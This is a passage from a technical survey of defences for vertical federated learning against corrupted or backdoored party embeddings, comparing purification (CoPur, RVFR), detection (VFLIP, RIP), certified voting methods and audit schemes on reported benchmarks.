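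They also chose the attack's settings based on the undefended model. On ExtraSensory, they used 30 steps of size 0.5 because this was enough to defeat that model. On NUS-WIDE, they used 50 steps of size 0.1. If they used the common version of this attack, in which each step changes every number by at most the step size, no number would move by more than 15 on ExtraSensory or 5 on NUS-WIDE, even though the attack had no formal limit.

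On NUS-WIDE, manifold projection and CoPur both scored higher against the attacker who knew the server's model and all the honest blocks than against feature-flipping, which requires no such knowledge. Manifold projection scored 81.3% and 64.3% respectively, and CoPur scored 83.7% and 82.1%. This is a warning sign, because extra knowledge should make an attacker more dangerous. The two tests are not fully comparable, since one attack aimed for a particular label and the other for any wrong label, and the test sets contained 1,000 and 10,000 cases. Still, this pattern often means that the better-informed attacker optimised the wrong function.

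An adaptive attack on manifold projection is simple, because the attacker only has to replace f(h) with f(R(h)) and follow the new gradient. CoPur takes more work because its output comes from up to 110 steps of gradient descent. If J is the function that a search minimises and η is its step length, each step has the form

l_{t+1} = l_t − η ∇J(l_t, h).

The attacker can run these steps, record each intermediate vector and apply the chain rule backwards from the predicted label to h_adv. This shows how a small change in the false blocks would alter the prediction. The attacker then changes the blocks and repeats the process.

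This would have been feasible. At three seconds per purification, running 30 attack steps on each of the 465 ExtraSensory cases would take about 12 hours on one GPU. Calculating the gradients would multiply that time, but Liu and colleagues had eight GPUs.

However, the gradient can mislead an attacker who starts too far from the estimate. In the ℓ2,1 cost, a false block pulls on the estimate with the same strength at any distance. Moving the block changes only the direction of the pull, and changes it less the further away the block is. If the false block is 1,000 units from the estimate, moving it by one unit barely affects the result. An attack that starts from very large values can therefore appear to have failed when a smaller false block would succeed.

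A better approach is to start from the clean set. The attacker looks for a code z whose decoded vector D(z) has the target label but stays close to the true vector in the honest blocks. For example, it can minimise

ℓ(f(D(z)), y_A) + μ Σ_{i∉B} ‖D(z)_i − l*_i‖,

where B is the set of corrupted parties and μ determines how much closeness matters. The corrupted parties then send their blocks of D(z). If the autoencoder reproduces both vectors exactly, the attack defeats ℓ2,1 minimisation whenever D(z) differs from l* by less total length in the honest blocks than in the corrupted ones, just as with a subspace.

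This attack needs no gradient through the purification step. It also tests the theory, because an attack that gives the false vector a lower objective value than the true one has found a pair of clean vectors that violates the condition of Theorem 2. If a thorough search found no such pair for any group of q parties, that would be much better evidence for the condition than the feature-flipping results, though not proof. Liu and colleagues report no test of this kind.

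### False blocks that look genuine

Based on their own experiments, Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *RIP* that CoPur can remove the influence of a few parties whose blocks conflict with the rest, but has difficulty removing malicious influence that stays close to the clean set.

The main example is an attack called LR-BA. The attacker trains a small network on an auxiliary dataset to infer the label from the attacker's own embedding. The attacker then averages its embeddings of cases that this network confidently assigns to the target class, and adjusts that average until the network predicts the target label. The attacker doesn't need access to the server's model or to the labels in the training set.

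Cho and colleagues tested one attacker among four parties and several attackers among eight. Their data included three image collections and two financial datasets, one on credit and one on bank marketing. They report that CoPur was vulnerable to LR-BA in most scenarios, because the target class's embedding can lie within the clean set.

LR-BA was not designed for CoPur and uses no information about the purification step, so a tailored attack could be stronger. Cho and colleagues had an interest in finding weaknesses in CoPur because they were promoting a rival defence, which checks each party's block against a prediction from the others. But the recovery theory predicts the weakness they describe.

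An attack succeeds only if the whole vector looks plausible, not just the attacker's block. The attack works when the honest blocks leave the label uncertain, as in the treadmill example. The server then finds a clean vector that matches everything it received, which leaves no residual to examine.

Feature-flipping reverses a block's sign and makes it ten times larger, so the false block is usually easy to recognise. It matches no genuine case, and the server can often find a clean vector that agrees with the other blocks and differs greatly from the flipped one. The attack was a good test of manifold projection, whose error grows with the size of the attack, but a weaker test of CoPur, which can exploit a large error confined to one block.

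A perturbation close to the clean set can also change the classifier's prediction even when recovery succeeds in the sense of Theorem 4. The theorem allows an error of up to Δ, which can be enough to move the purified vector across the decision boundary.

### Independent tests

Independent evaluation of CoPur is still scarce. *MARS-VFL* (2025) is a benchmark that compares vertical federated learning methods on efficiency, robustness and security. It uses data from practical applications in which the parties hold different features. This would address a weakness of the 2022 tests, in which the NUS-WIDE parties came from splitting a single list of features and most of the ExtraSensory parties were parts of one phone. But the benchmark's abstract mentions no purification method and gives no accuracy figures to compare with CoPur's.

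*Robust Federated Inference* tests CoPur directly, but in a different setting. Each of 17 parties has its own complete classifier, trained on a different share of the data. All the parties classify the same picture or news article and send the server a score for every possible class, so the blocks contain class scores instead of embeddings. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AG-News, which contains news articles.

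Without an attack, CoPur classified 73.0% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when the parties' training data differed moderately. Under feature-flipping, its accuracy fell almost to chance (10% with ten classes) when the amplification factor rose from 1 to 16 with one false party, and also when the number of false parties rose from one to four with the factor at 2.

A lack of redundancy probably does not explain the failure with one false party, since 16 honest classifiers had scored the same picture. Purification may have failed because the search started from the received vector, in which case a larger false value would give it a worse starting point. A poorly fitted autoencoder could also be the cause.

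In the 2022 tests, by contrast, CoPur withstood an amplification factor of 20 from three of ten parties. Implementation differences may explain part of the gap. The new tests trained autoencoders for 50 to 150 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 400 in the original, although they used 10 to 40 purification steps and Liu and colleagues used 10. The researchers were also comparing CoPur with their own defence. Still, CoPur's guarantee is not dependable in practice if the method works with one autoencoder and fails with another.

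They also used a new attack in which each false party gives the second most likely class the highest score. Against CoPur, the false party gives that class twice its largest honest score and every other class the negative of that amount. They chose a factor of two because larger values harmed CoPur so much. Even so, CoPur lost a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AG-News, but relatively little on CIFAR-100.

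*Robust Federated Inference* suggests that having more classes makes the scores sparser, which helps CoPur. This is doubtful, because CoPur depends on how many blocks are false, not on how many entries within a block are small. The CIFAR-100 parties may have agreed more closely because they had all adapted the same pretrained model, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since the AG-News parties also shared one.

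Some of the 2022 findings did replicate. Manifold projection again did worse than CoPur under attack, so searching for a block-sparse explanation still helped. On clean data, manifold projection was again slightly more accurate, by at most 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and AG-News and by 2.5 to 3.9 points on CIFAR-100. Replacing the reconstruction limit with a penalty may have reduced CoPur's accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on ExtraSensory.

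In this setting, the server also has the simpler option of requiring each party to send probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which prevents any party from sending an enormous value. When four of the 17 parties flipped their outputs at a factor of 2, averaging the probabilities gave 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A server that receives embeddings cannot average them in this way, because embeddings have no such natural limits and entries from different parties need not have the same meaning.

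## Learning the clean set from poisoned training data

CoPur's guarantees assume that every embedding used to train the autoencoder was genuine. An attacker present during training can send false embeddings and so change the clean set the autoencoder learns.

Suppose five parties should all send the same number, so clean vectors have the form (a, a, a, a, a). In some training cases, party 5 sends an unrelated number b instead, which gives (a, a, a, a, b). An autoencoder with a two-number code can reproduce both kinds of vector exactly by storing a and b. The learned set then contains vectors that differ only in party 5's block, so the leverage constant for one corruption falls from 4/5 to 0. At prediction time, the server accepts whatever party 5 sends, even though the other four parties still agree.

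Liu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *RVFR*, proposed a training procedure to prevent this, a year before CoPur. They consider a backdoor attack, in which the attacker wants the model to give a particular target label to cases that contain a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses, and to work normally on all other cases. A malicious party therefore sends embeddings that resemble those of the target class for cases with the trigger, and ordinary embeddings for the rest.

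### The four stages of RVFR

1. **Quarantined training.** The server trains each party's network separately, using a temporary classifier that receives only that party's embedding. It then records the party's final embedding of every training case.
2. **Learning the clean set.** The server disconnects from the parties and trains a robust autoencoder on the recorded embeddings, on the assumption that only a few cases are poisoned.
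3. **Purification.** For each training case, the server looks for the autoencoder output with the smallest sum of block distances from the received vector. This is the first of the two searches in CoPur.
4. **Server training.** The server trains its classifier on the purified vectors and their labels.

At prediction time, the server purifies each new vector in the same way before classifying it.

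The first stage stops a malicious party from influencing the honest parties' networks through the shared classifier. It also prevents those networks from learning to complement one another, which may reduce accuracy. But because each network must predict the label alone, the networks' embeddings probably overlap more, and purification depends on that overlap.

### Few poisoned cases, and few false blocks in each

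The recorded embeddings form a matrix H with one column per training case and one group of rows per party. If one of ten parties poisons ten of 1,000 cases, the false numbers appear only in that party's rows of those ten columns. Stage 2 relies on few columns being poisoned, and stage 3 relies on few blocks within each column being false.

In the example with five equal numbers, suppose one poisoned column is (3, 3, 3, 3, 9). The other columns show that clean vectors have five equal entries, so stage 2 can identify this column as poisoned. But stage 2 measures the error in a column by its Euclidean length, so the closest clean vector has entries of 4.2, the average, instead of 3. Stage 3 minimises the sum of the block errors, which gives the correct value of 3.

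Stage 2 cannot restore poisoned columns in general because its theory allows every number in them to be false. Vaswani, Bouwmans and colleagues (2017) draw the same distinction in their overview of the field, *Robust Subspace Learning*. A method may recover the whole clean matrix if errors affect only a few entries of each column, but it can recover only the subspace if they affect entire columns. In RVFR, the honest parties' blocks remain intact in each poisoned column, and stage 3 uses them once the clean set is known. The server could delete the poisoned training cases instead, but it needs purification anyway to handle attacks at prediction time.

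The limit on poisoned columns applies to the total across all parties. If three malicious parties each poison a different 1% of the cases, 3% of the columns are poisoned. An attacker willing to ruin the model's ordinary accuracy could poison every column, leaving stage 2 with no reliable data to learn from.

### Recovering a subspace when some columns are false

If the clean set is a subspace, the server can use a robust form of principal component analysis (PCA), which normally finds the subspace with the smallest total squared distance from the data. Even one false column can change the result of ordinary PCA arbitrarily. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, instead split H into a clean part L and a corrupted part H − L by solving a convex problem:

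minimise ‖L‖\* + λ Σⱼ ‖(H − L)ⱼ‖.

Here (H − L)ⱼ is column j of the corrupted part, so the second term is the ℓ2,1 norm with training cases in place of parties. The first term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of L, which measure how far the data extend in each principal direction. The nuclear norm is a convex substitute for the rank r, the number of dimensions the clean columns span.

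Let β be the share of false columns. Xu and colleagues proved that, with a suitable λ, the program recovers the clean subspace exactly if

β/(1 − β) ≤ 9/(121μr),

where μ measures how unevenly the subspace depends on individual cases. The program also identifies every false column outside the subspace. The errors can have any size, and the server needs only an upper limit on the number of false columns to choose λ.

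For r = 5 and μ = 1, the right-hand side is 9/605, or about 0.0149, so up to about 1.5% of the cases may be poisoned. That is about 880 cases in a training set of 60,000, the size CoPur used for NUS-WIDE. With r = 50, the limit would be 89 cases.

The condition on μ, called incoherence, requires that no direction of the clean subspace depend on just a few training cases. Each clean case has an influence on the subspace between 0 and 1, and these influences add up to r. The smallest valid μ is the largest influence divided by the average, so it equals 1 when all cases have the same influence. A case that supplies a whole direction by itself has an influence of 1, the maximum.

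For example, suppose that r = 5 and that one direction, perhaps the minutes a volunteer spent on a treadmill, appears in only ten of 60,000 cases, with equal strength in each. Each of the ten has an influence of at least 0.1, while the average is 5/60,000, so μ is at least 1,200. The guarantee then does not cover even one poisoned case. The difficulty is real, because ten similar false cases could look just like ten rare genuine ones.

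Xu and colleagues point out that no method can succeed on every dataset once the false share reaches 1/(r + 1). If the cases fall into r + 1 equal groups, each along its own direction, then any r of the groups span an r-dimensional subspace, so any one group could be the false one. For r = 5, this limit is about 17%, eleven times what the theorem allows.

In simulations with 400 columns, the method succeeded with 100 random false columns at rank 20, but it tolerated far fewer when the false columns were all identical. A backdoor attack is closer to the identical columns, because it moves every triggered example towards the same class. Noise also weakens the guarantee. Its constant falls from 9/121 to 9/1024, and recovery is only approximate. For r = 5 and μ = 1, the tolerable share of false columns falls to about 0.18%.

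The method can flag genuine cases that are unusual. In a test on 220 handwritten ones and 11 sevens, it flagged all the sevens but also two ones written in an unusual style.

### What Liu and colleagues prove for the robust autoencoder

The robust autoencoder extends this program to curved sets. It keeps the penalty on false columns, but requires the autoencoder to reproduce every column of L and replaces the nuclear norm with a penalty on the codes. This penalty is the sum of the row lengths of a matrix that holds the codes of all the training cases, with one row per code number. It tends to set unnecessary rows to zero, so the network uses fewer dimensions. In practice, the server uses a squared penalty instead of requiring exact reproduction, and alternates between updating L and training the network.

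Liu and colleagues prove that the autoencoder recovers the correct clean set only when that set is a subspace. The network must also be linear, with no bias terms, orthonormal weight matrices, and a code of exactly r numbers. For such a network, the code penalty is never smaller than the nuclear norm, and the two are equal when the encoder's rows are the principal directions of L. The global minimum therefore gives the same subspace as robust PCA, under the same limit on poisoned cases.

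This result justifies the design but adds little practical protection. A server with linear features could solve the convex program directly, which requires neither r nor a guarantee that network training reaches the global minimum.

For nonlinear features, Liu and colleagues assume that stage 2 has succeeded. Their purification theorem, an early version of CoPur's Theorem 2, requires an autoencoder that reproduces every clean vector exactly. They acknowledge that nobody had proved a robust autoencoder learns a curved set correctly from corrupted data. The guarantee for the complete procedure therefore doesn't cover learning the clean set from poisoned data.

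### The backdoor experiments

Liu and colleagues tested RVFR in two settings on NUS-WIDE, a dataset they later used for CoPur. The first setting had four parties, two with image features and two with text features, as in the CoPur tests. The second had two parties, one with all the image features and one with all the text features. Each party sent 32 numbers. The last party, which held text features, was malicious. The trigger was a value of 1 in the last text feature, and the target label was "buildings".

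The attack came from earlier work by Yang Liu, Yi and Chen. Parties normally have no labels, so they assume the attacker knows at least one training case from the target class. When the server sends back the gradients, the malicious party replaces those for the triggered cases with the gradient for the known case, so its network learns to give triggered cases an embedding typical of the target class.

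The comparison included two defences that alter the gradients the server sends to the parties. One adds noise, and the other removes most of the entries (sparsification). Backdoor success is the share of triggered test cases that received the target label.

| Setting and measure | No defence | Noise | Sparsification | RVFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four parties, ordinary accuracy | 86.4% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 83.5% |
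| Four parties, backdoor success | 49.3% | 31.7% | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| Two parties, ordinary accuracy | 86.6% | 82.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Two parties, backdoor success | 99.3% | 35.3% | 23.5% | 9.5% |

RVFR reduced backdoor success the most in both settings. With four parties, the remaining 3.6% may come entirely from the model's ordinary errors. If the model had the same five labels to choose from as in CoPur's tests, and those errors were spread evenly, about 4% of cases would get any given wrong label. RVFR lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, more than either of the other defences did.

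The result with two parties is harder to explain because the purification theorem requires more than half the parties to be honest, and only one of the two was. Quarantined training might account for some of the protection, or the image features might have influenced the reconstruction more than the text features did. The experiments did not test the stages separately, so they cannot show which stages mattered. They also used only one dataset and an attack that predates RVFR and was not designed to evade purification.

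### Later work on contaminated training data

When the clean set is linear, later methods can do better than the 2010 guarantee. *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery* (Lerman, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that minimises the sum of the distances from the training cases to the subspace, using a weighted PCA in each round. It proves that the method converges to the true subspace from any starting point if the clean cases lie exactly in that subspace and are well spread out, and the false cases are not too large or too closely aligned. A server can limit the size of the false cases by scaling every case to length one, which keeps the clean cases in the subspace, but an attacker can still align the false cases.

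Chen, Ma and Fattahi (2025), in *RANSAC Revisited*, tested such an attack. The clean cases spanned ten of 100 dimensions, and the false ones all lay in two others. An earlier version of the reweighting method and several competing methods failed quickly as the share of false cases grew.

Their own method, RANSAC+, starts with a small random batch of cases and finds the subspace it spans. It doubles the batch until at least half of the remaining cases lie close to that subspace. Chen and colleagues proved that this stage works with up to 10% false cases, even if the attacker has seen all the data. But the batch may include false cases, so the subspace can contain false directions as well as all the true ones. That would cause the same problem for purification as in the example with party 5.

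A second stage therefore draws many more batches and looks for one with no poisoned cases, which spans fewer dimensions. Its running time grows exponentially with r, but this matters less when poisoning is rare. A random batch of 128 is clean about 28% of the time if 1% of cases are poisoned, but only about once in 700,000 batches if 10% are.

A tolerance of 10% at any rank is consistent with the limit of 1/(r + 1) because Chen and colleagues assume that most clean cases extend noticeably in every direction of the subspace. This assumption rules out the example with r + 1 separate groups, but it also rules out a direction that appears only in rare treadmill sessions.

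Recent work on autoencoders has concentrated on finding the false cases early in training. In *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied a network with one hidden layer and a fixed decoder, trained on clustered data with some outliers. They proved that during a limited period of training, the network reconstructs every genuine case better than any well-separated outlier. The period is longer when there are fewer outliers and the clusters are similar in size. Small clusters shorten it because the network may treat them as outliers.

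"Well-separated" means that the change to a case is larger than the greatest possible distance between genuine cases in the two closest clusters. A backdoor attack may not meet this condition. If a malicious party replaces its block with one from a genuine case in the closest other cluster, the change cannot exceed the distance between the two cases' complete vectors, so the theorem does not apply to the poisoned case.

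*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to clean a dataset without knowing how much of it is contaminated. The method tracks how closely the direction of each case matches that of its reconstruction over the first rounds of training, and removes cases whose similarity over those rounds is unusual. Across eight anomaly detectors and ten datasets, this improved the F1 score, which penalizes both missed anomalies and false alarms, by 11.2% on average. The paper gives no guarantee of recovery, and the method might miss a backdoor that gives many cases similar embeddings.

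Such a filter could run before stage 2 of RVFR, but this would not prove that the autoencoder then learns the correct curved set. Masakuna and colleagues accept that their method may remove rare but genuine cases. If it removed the treadmill sessions, the autoencoder might not learn to reproduce data from someone running while their phone lies still. The server could then wrongly alter accurate data from the watch during a later treadmill run.

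## Detecting, discarding or outvoting corrupted blocks

CoPur and RVFR search the clean set for a vector that matches most of the received blocks. Other defences also rely on the attacker controlling only a few blocks, but avoid this search. Some try to identify the false blocks and delete them, which turns corruptions into erasures. Others let the parties vote on the label, so a few false blocks cannot change the result.

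### Finding the false block and rebuilding the vector

*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) defends against backdoors by checking the parties' blocks against one another. The server trains a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input, on the embeddings from the last round of ordinary training. Half of the updates teach it to predict one party's block from all the others, and half teach it to predict that block from a single other party's block.

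At prediction time, let ĥ_{j→i} be the network's prediction of party i's block from party j's block alone. The anomaly score

s_{j→i} = ‖hᵢ − ĥ_{j→i}‖

measures how poorly the two blocks fit together. If it exceeds a threshold, usually two standard deviations above the average score in training, party i receives a vote against it. The server deletes every block with more than M/2 votes against it. The network then rebuilds all the blocks from the remaining ones, and the server classifies the result.

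This can reveal a backdoor because the malicious party doesn't control the server's labels. During training, it can add its trigger only to cases that already have the target label, so the autoencoder learns the trigger together with honest blocks typical of that label. When the malicious party later adds the trigger to a case from another class, the honest blocks no longer match the trigger and the scores rise.

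If q parties collude, at most M − q honest blocks count against each of them. This exceeds M/2 only when q < M/2, the usual limit for recovery. Small systems have little margin, since detecting one attacker among four parties requires all three honest votes, and detecting three colluders among eight requires all five. An honest party whose data provide little information about the attacker's can therefore prevent detection, unless the false block looks unusual by itself.

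Comparing blocks in pairs also misses redundancy that appears only when several blocks are combined. In the earlier system with readings x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, suppose the correct values are (3, 1, 4, 2, 5) and an attacker changes the third to 9. Minimising the ℓ1 norm corrects this error. But if both unknowns vary widely, any single other reading is compatible with 9, and it takes two to contradict it. VFLIP's vote could therefore miss an error that sparse recovery would correct.

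Cho and colleagues tested two backdoor attacks on three image collections, as well as on NUS-WIDE and a bank-marketing dataset. BadVFL plants the trigger in the attacking party's raw data, and VILLAIN adds a pattern to its embedding. They report that VFLIP reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. Accuracy on clean cases fell by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points with one attacker among four parties, and by 2.1 to 4.2 points with three among eight. The reconstruction step mattered most for weak triggers, which can pass the vote but lose much of their effect when the network reconstructs the block.

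They also designed an adaptive attack. The autoencoder learns from the last training round, so in that round the attacker adds its trigger to some cases that don't have the target label. The autoencoder then learns to accept the trigger next to the honest blocks in those cases. But the server's classifier trains on the same cases and learns a weaker link between the trigger and the target label. As the attacker poisoned more of these cases, its success against VFLIP rose slightly, while its success against an undefended model fell sharply.

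This attack targets the autoencoder's training and leaves a more direct attack untested. An attacker who knows the trained network could search for a block that changes the label while keeping the anomaly scores below their thresholds. The network is differentiable, so this search would be easier than attacking through CoPur's many purification steps.

VFLIP's tests compared it with two ways of pruning a network, adding noise to the embeddings, and a form of private training, but not with CoPur or RVFR. In *RIP*, Cho and colleagues apply the same principle to attacks at prediction time and compare the resulting defense with CoPur. RIP predicts each party's block from the others, removes blocks with large errors and classifies the autoencoder's output. It assumes that fewer than half the parties are malicious. Cho and colleagues report that it resisted every attack they tried, including the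 LR-BA attack described earlier.

With a single attacker, RIP raised accuracy under attack by an average factor of 18 compared with no defence. The factor is this large mostly because the undefended models did so badly, since an 18-fold increase is possible only from an accuracy of about 5.6% or lower.

### Voting on subsets of blocks

If only a label is needed, the server can classify the input without recovering the true feature vector. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019), the server keeps a random subset of the features, hides the rest and classifies what remains. It repeats this thousands of times and outputs the most common label. In the 2022 CoPur tests, which kept or hid all of a party's features together, randomised ablation often performed best among the methods compared with CoPur.

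The guarantee depends on how often a subset contains a false block. Suppose the server keeps k of M blocks and the attacker controls q. A subset without false blocks gives the same label as before the attack, so the attack can change a label's share of the votes by at most

Δ = 1 − C(M − q, k)/C(M, k),

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from M. If the leading label has a share p of the votes and p − Δ is above one half, that label still wins after any attack on q blocks. The server can carry out this check on the vector it receives. If the vector is already corrupted, the same bound ensures that its prediction matches the one for the true vector.

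With ten parties, the leading label needs more than the following share of the votes:

| Blocks kept | One false party | Two false parties | Three false parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 88% | impossible |
| 3 | 80% | impossible | impossible |

Keeping fewer blocks lowers the required vote share but makes each prediction less accurate. Levine and Feizi worked with single pixels and estimated the vote shares from 10,000 random subsets per image, so their guarantee holds with 95% confidence. With ten parties there are only 45 pairs, so a server could count every vote and remove the sampling uncertainty.

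On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the best setting kept 45 of 784 pixels and gave 96.7% accuracy. For at least half of all test images, no change to eight pixels could alter the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the same guarantee covered seven pixels, but accuracy was only 78.3%, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary network.

The certificates can understate a classifier's robustness. When Levine and Feizi attacked the MNIST classifier with a standard search method, the median attack had to change 31 pixels to succeed. The true tolerance for a typical image lies between the guaranteed eight pixels and 31, and a better attack could lower the upper figure.

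Their classifier can also detect which pixels are missing, because each missing pixel has a code that no real colour uses. A concurrent method instead replaced these pixels with random values, which made them look like ordinary data. Its median certificates were four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet, compared with eight and 16 for ablation.

### Giving each party one vote

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) describe feature partition aggregation. They divide the features into groups that do not overlap and train a separate model on each group, and every model casts one vote. A false feature can change only the vote of the model that uses it, so if each group contains one party's features, q false parties can change at most q votes.

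Suppose ten parties vote on what a volunteer is doing, with seven votes for running, two for sitting and one for walking. The most damaging change is to move a vote from running to sitting, which reduces the lead of five by two. After two such changes, running still wins by five votes to four. After three, it loses by four to five. The prediction is therefore certain to withstand two false parties. In general, if the leading label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction withstands

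r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

false parties, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up, the server must first subtract one from the lead. With seven votes to three, for example, two changes produce a tie, so the tie-break rule decides whether r is two or one.

This guarantee requires neither sampling nor a description of the clean set. It also covers poisoned training data if the training labels are correct, because a party that falsifies its features in every training case still controls only one model. RVFR's quarantined training isolates the parties in the same way, but RVFR then combines their embeddings, while this method keeps the parties separate until the vote.

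The isolation reduces accuracy because no model can use relationships between groups. In the treadmill example, the watch registers running while the phone lies still, and a model given data from both could learn to recognise a treadmill session from this mismatch. A model given only the watch data cannot distinguish the session from an outdoor run, and one given only the phone data cannot distinguish it from sitting. A majority vote among such models would not fix this.

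Hammoudeh and Lowd measured how much accuracy the two defences lose on images and on two numerical datasets, one of temperatures and one of house prices. A predicted temperature counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true value, and a predicted house price if it is within 15%. Both defences use the settings that gave their largest median certificates, and the ablation results use a later, tighter analysis than Levine and Feizi's.

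| Dataset | Ordinary model | Partition: accuracy and median certificate | Ablation: accuracy and median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 62.4%, 13 pixels | 64.7%, 10 pixels |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 87.2%, 12 pixels | 93.1%, 10 pixels |
| Temperature | 92.6% | 76.1%, 4 features | 75.2%, 1 feature |
| House prices | 88.1% | 65.5%, 3 features | 67.2%, 1 feature |

They describe the added protection as coming "essentially for free". That is fair compared with randomised ablation, but the method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 33 percentage points lower than an ordinary model's. Using fewer models reduces the loss. With ten models instead of 115, accuracy was about 86% and the median certificate was four pixels.

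A server with ten real parties might do worse than this, because parties bring whatever features they have, and some may hardly be able to predict the label alone. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd instead gave each model pixels spread evenly across the picture, so every model received a coarse version of the same scene. Compared with random groups, this raised the share of images certified at a given level by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10.

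The image results also depend on a second round of voting. In this run-off, each model votes for whichever of the top two labels it scores higher, so models that first chose another label still help decide between the two. The run-off raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST, without changing the models.

Both voting methods can succeed when the feature vector cannot be recovered, but only if enough separate blocks or small subsets indicate the right label. Recovery can succeed even when no single block indicates the right label.

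### Learning how much to trust each party

In *Mixture of Predefined Experts*, Irureta, Azkune and colleagues (2026) limit a party's influence through the structure of the classifier. Their system, Split-MoPE, assumes that the party making the predictions has features of its own. It trains a small classifier, or expert, for every group of parties that includes that party. With three parties there are four experts, and with ten there are 512. Another network, the router, gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1, and the prediction is the weighted average of their outputs. If the other parties' data is useless, the router can rely on the expert that uses only the predicting party's data.

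They tested this on images divided between two parties. They then added one to five parties that sent only random noise and measured the drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dataset and method | 1 noisy | 2 noisy | 3 noisy | 4 noisy | 5 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, joined embeddings | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Split-MoPE | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, joined embeddings | 8.3 | 13.0 | 15.4 | 16.9 | 18.8 |
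| CIFAR-100, Split-MoPE | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 20.4 |

Split-MoPE lost less accuracy than an ordinary classifier on the joined embeddings in every case except CIFAR-100 with five noisy parties. With one or two noisy parties on CIFAR-10, the router gave no weight to any expert that used their blocks. The system can tolerate a majority of bad parties because it has a trusted block and the data the bad parties send is implausible.

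Irureta and colleagues describe the noisy parties as possibly malicious, but random noise is a poor model of an attack. The noise also affected training, so the router could learn to ignore parties that had never been useful. If a party behaved honestly during training and attacked later, the router would already have learned to rely on it. When both parties were honest, the expert that used both of their blocks received a weight of 0.99. If the second party then turned malicious, its block would still enter that expert, and the router would not have been trained to respond.

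### When there are only two parties

With two parties, one false block is half of the vector, so block sparsity does not help and a vote ends in a tie. VFLIP's rule cannot flag either block, because it requires more than one vote against a block and only one other party can vote.

The inference tampering attack of Huang and colleagues exploits this. The data party behaves honestly during training and uses the gradients it receives to infer some of the labels. It then trains its own approximation of the task party's classifier and uses it to look for one fixed change to its input data and one to its network. Together, these changes should make the classifier err while keeping the embedding close to the honest one. The data party does all of this in advance, so the attack adds no noticeable delay when requests arrive.

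| Dataset | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| Credit-card fraud | 98.0% | 48.6% |
| Medical images | 97.3% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.0% | 34.7% |

The average loss is 34.49 percentage points, and on the two financial tasks, which have two classes each, the result is close to chance. Huang and colleagues then tampered with half of the cases and ran three existing detectors, including VFLIP, presumably with an adjusted voting rule. Only 52.5% of the cases the detectors flagged had been tampered with, compared with the 50% expected from flagging at random.

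Their remedy is to check how the data party computed its embedding instead of whether the embedding looks plausible. The data party's computer needs a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose contents the owner can neither read nor change. The audit has four steps:

1. The task party secretly chooses a sample of the cases and sends their identifiers to the protected area.
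2. The protected area compares digital fingerprints of the data and the network with fingerprints stored earlier, to confirm that nobody has altered them.
3. It runs the first layers of the network, and an independent coordinator runs the rest.
4. The task party compares the result with the embedding that the data party sent.

The data party does not know which cases the audit covers. If it tampers with 10% of a large number of cases and the audit checks 50 cases, the chance that none of those 50 has been tampered with is about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so the audit has about a 99.5% chance of detecting the cheating. The audit runs alongside the normal predictions, and Huang and colleagues choose a sample small enough for both to finish at the same time.

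The paper reports that the audit detects tampering with 99.99% probability once the data party falsifies more than 5.4% of the cases. The 5.4% threshold is an average over four very different datasets. The paper's formula gives thresholds of about 0.1% and 0.01% for the two financial datasets but 12% and 16% for the two image datasets. The protected hardware runs image networks slowly, so the audit could check only about 0.4% of the images, compared with more than a third of the financial cases.

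The audit exposes a dishonest party but does not repair its blocks. The task party can stop the cooperation and reclaim its fees, but a data party that falsifies one valuable transaction will probably escape detection. The method also requires secure hardware and a coordinator that does not collude with the data party. Because the audit only compares data with an earlier copy, it would not detect data that were already false when the protected area first recorded them, and it cannot check a new reading from a live sensor, which has no earlier copy.

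Labelled test cases are another source of outside evidence. In *A Robust Detection and Correction Framework for GNN-based Vertical Federated Learning*, Yang, Fan and colleagues use them to find a malicious party among two to four parties that hold graph data. The server asks every party for its embeddings of the labelled cases and uses the Shapley value to measure how much each party's block helps. This value is the party's average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join.

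Suppose the classifier is right with only the honest block, but wrong with only the false block or with both. The honest block contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its value is the average, ½. The false block contributes 0 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, so its value is −½. The server adds up each party's values over all the test cases and treats the party with the lowest total as malicious. It then replaces that party's block with one from the training case whose other blocks are most similar.

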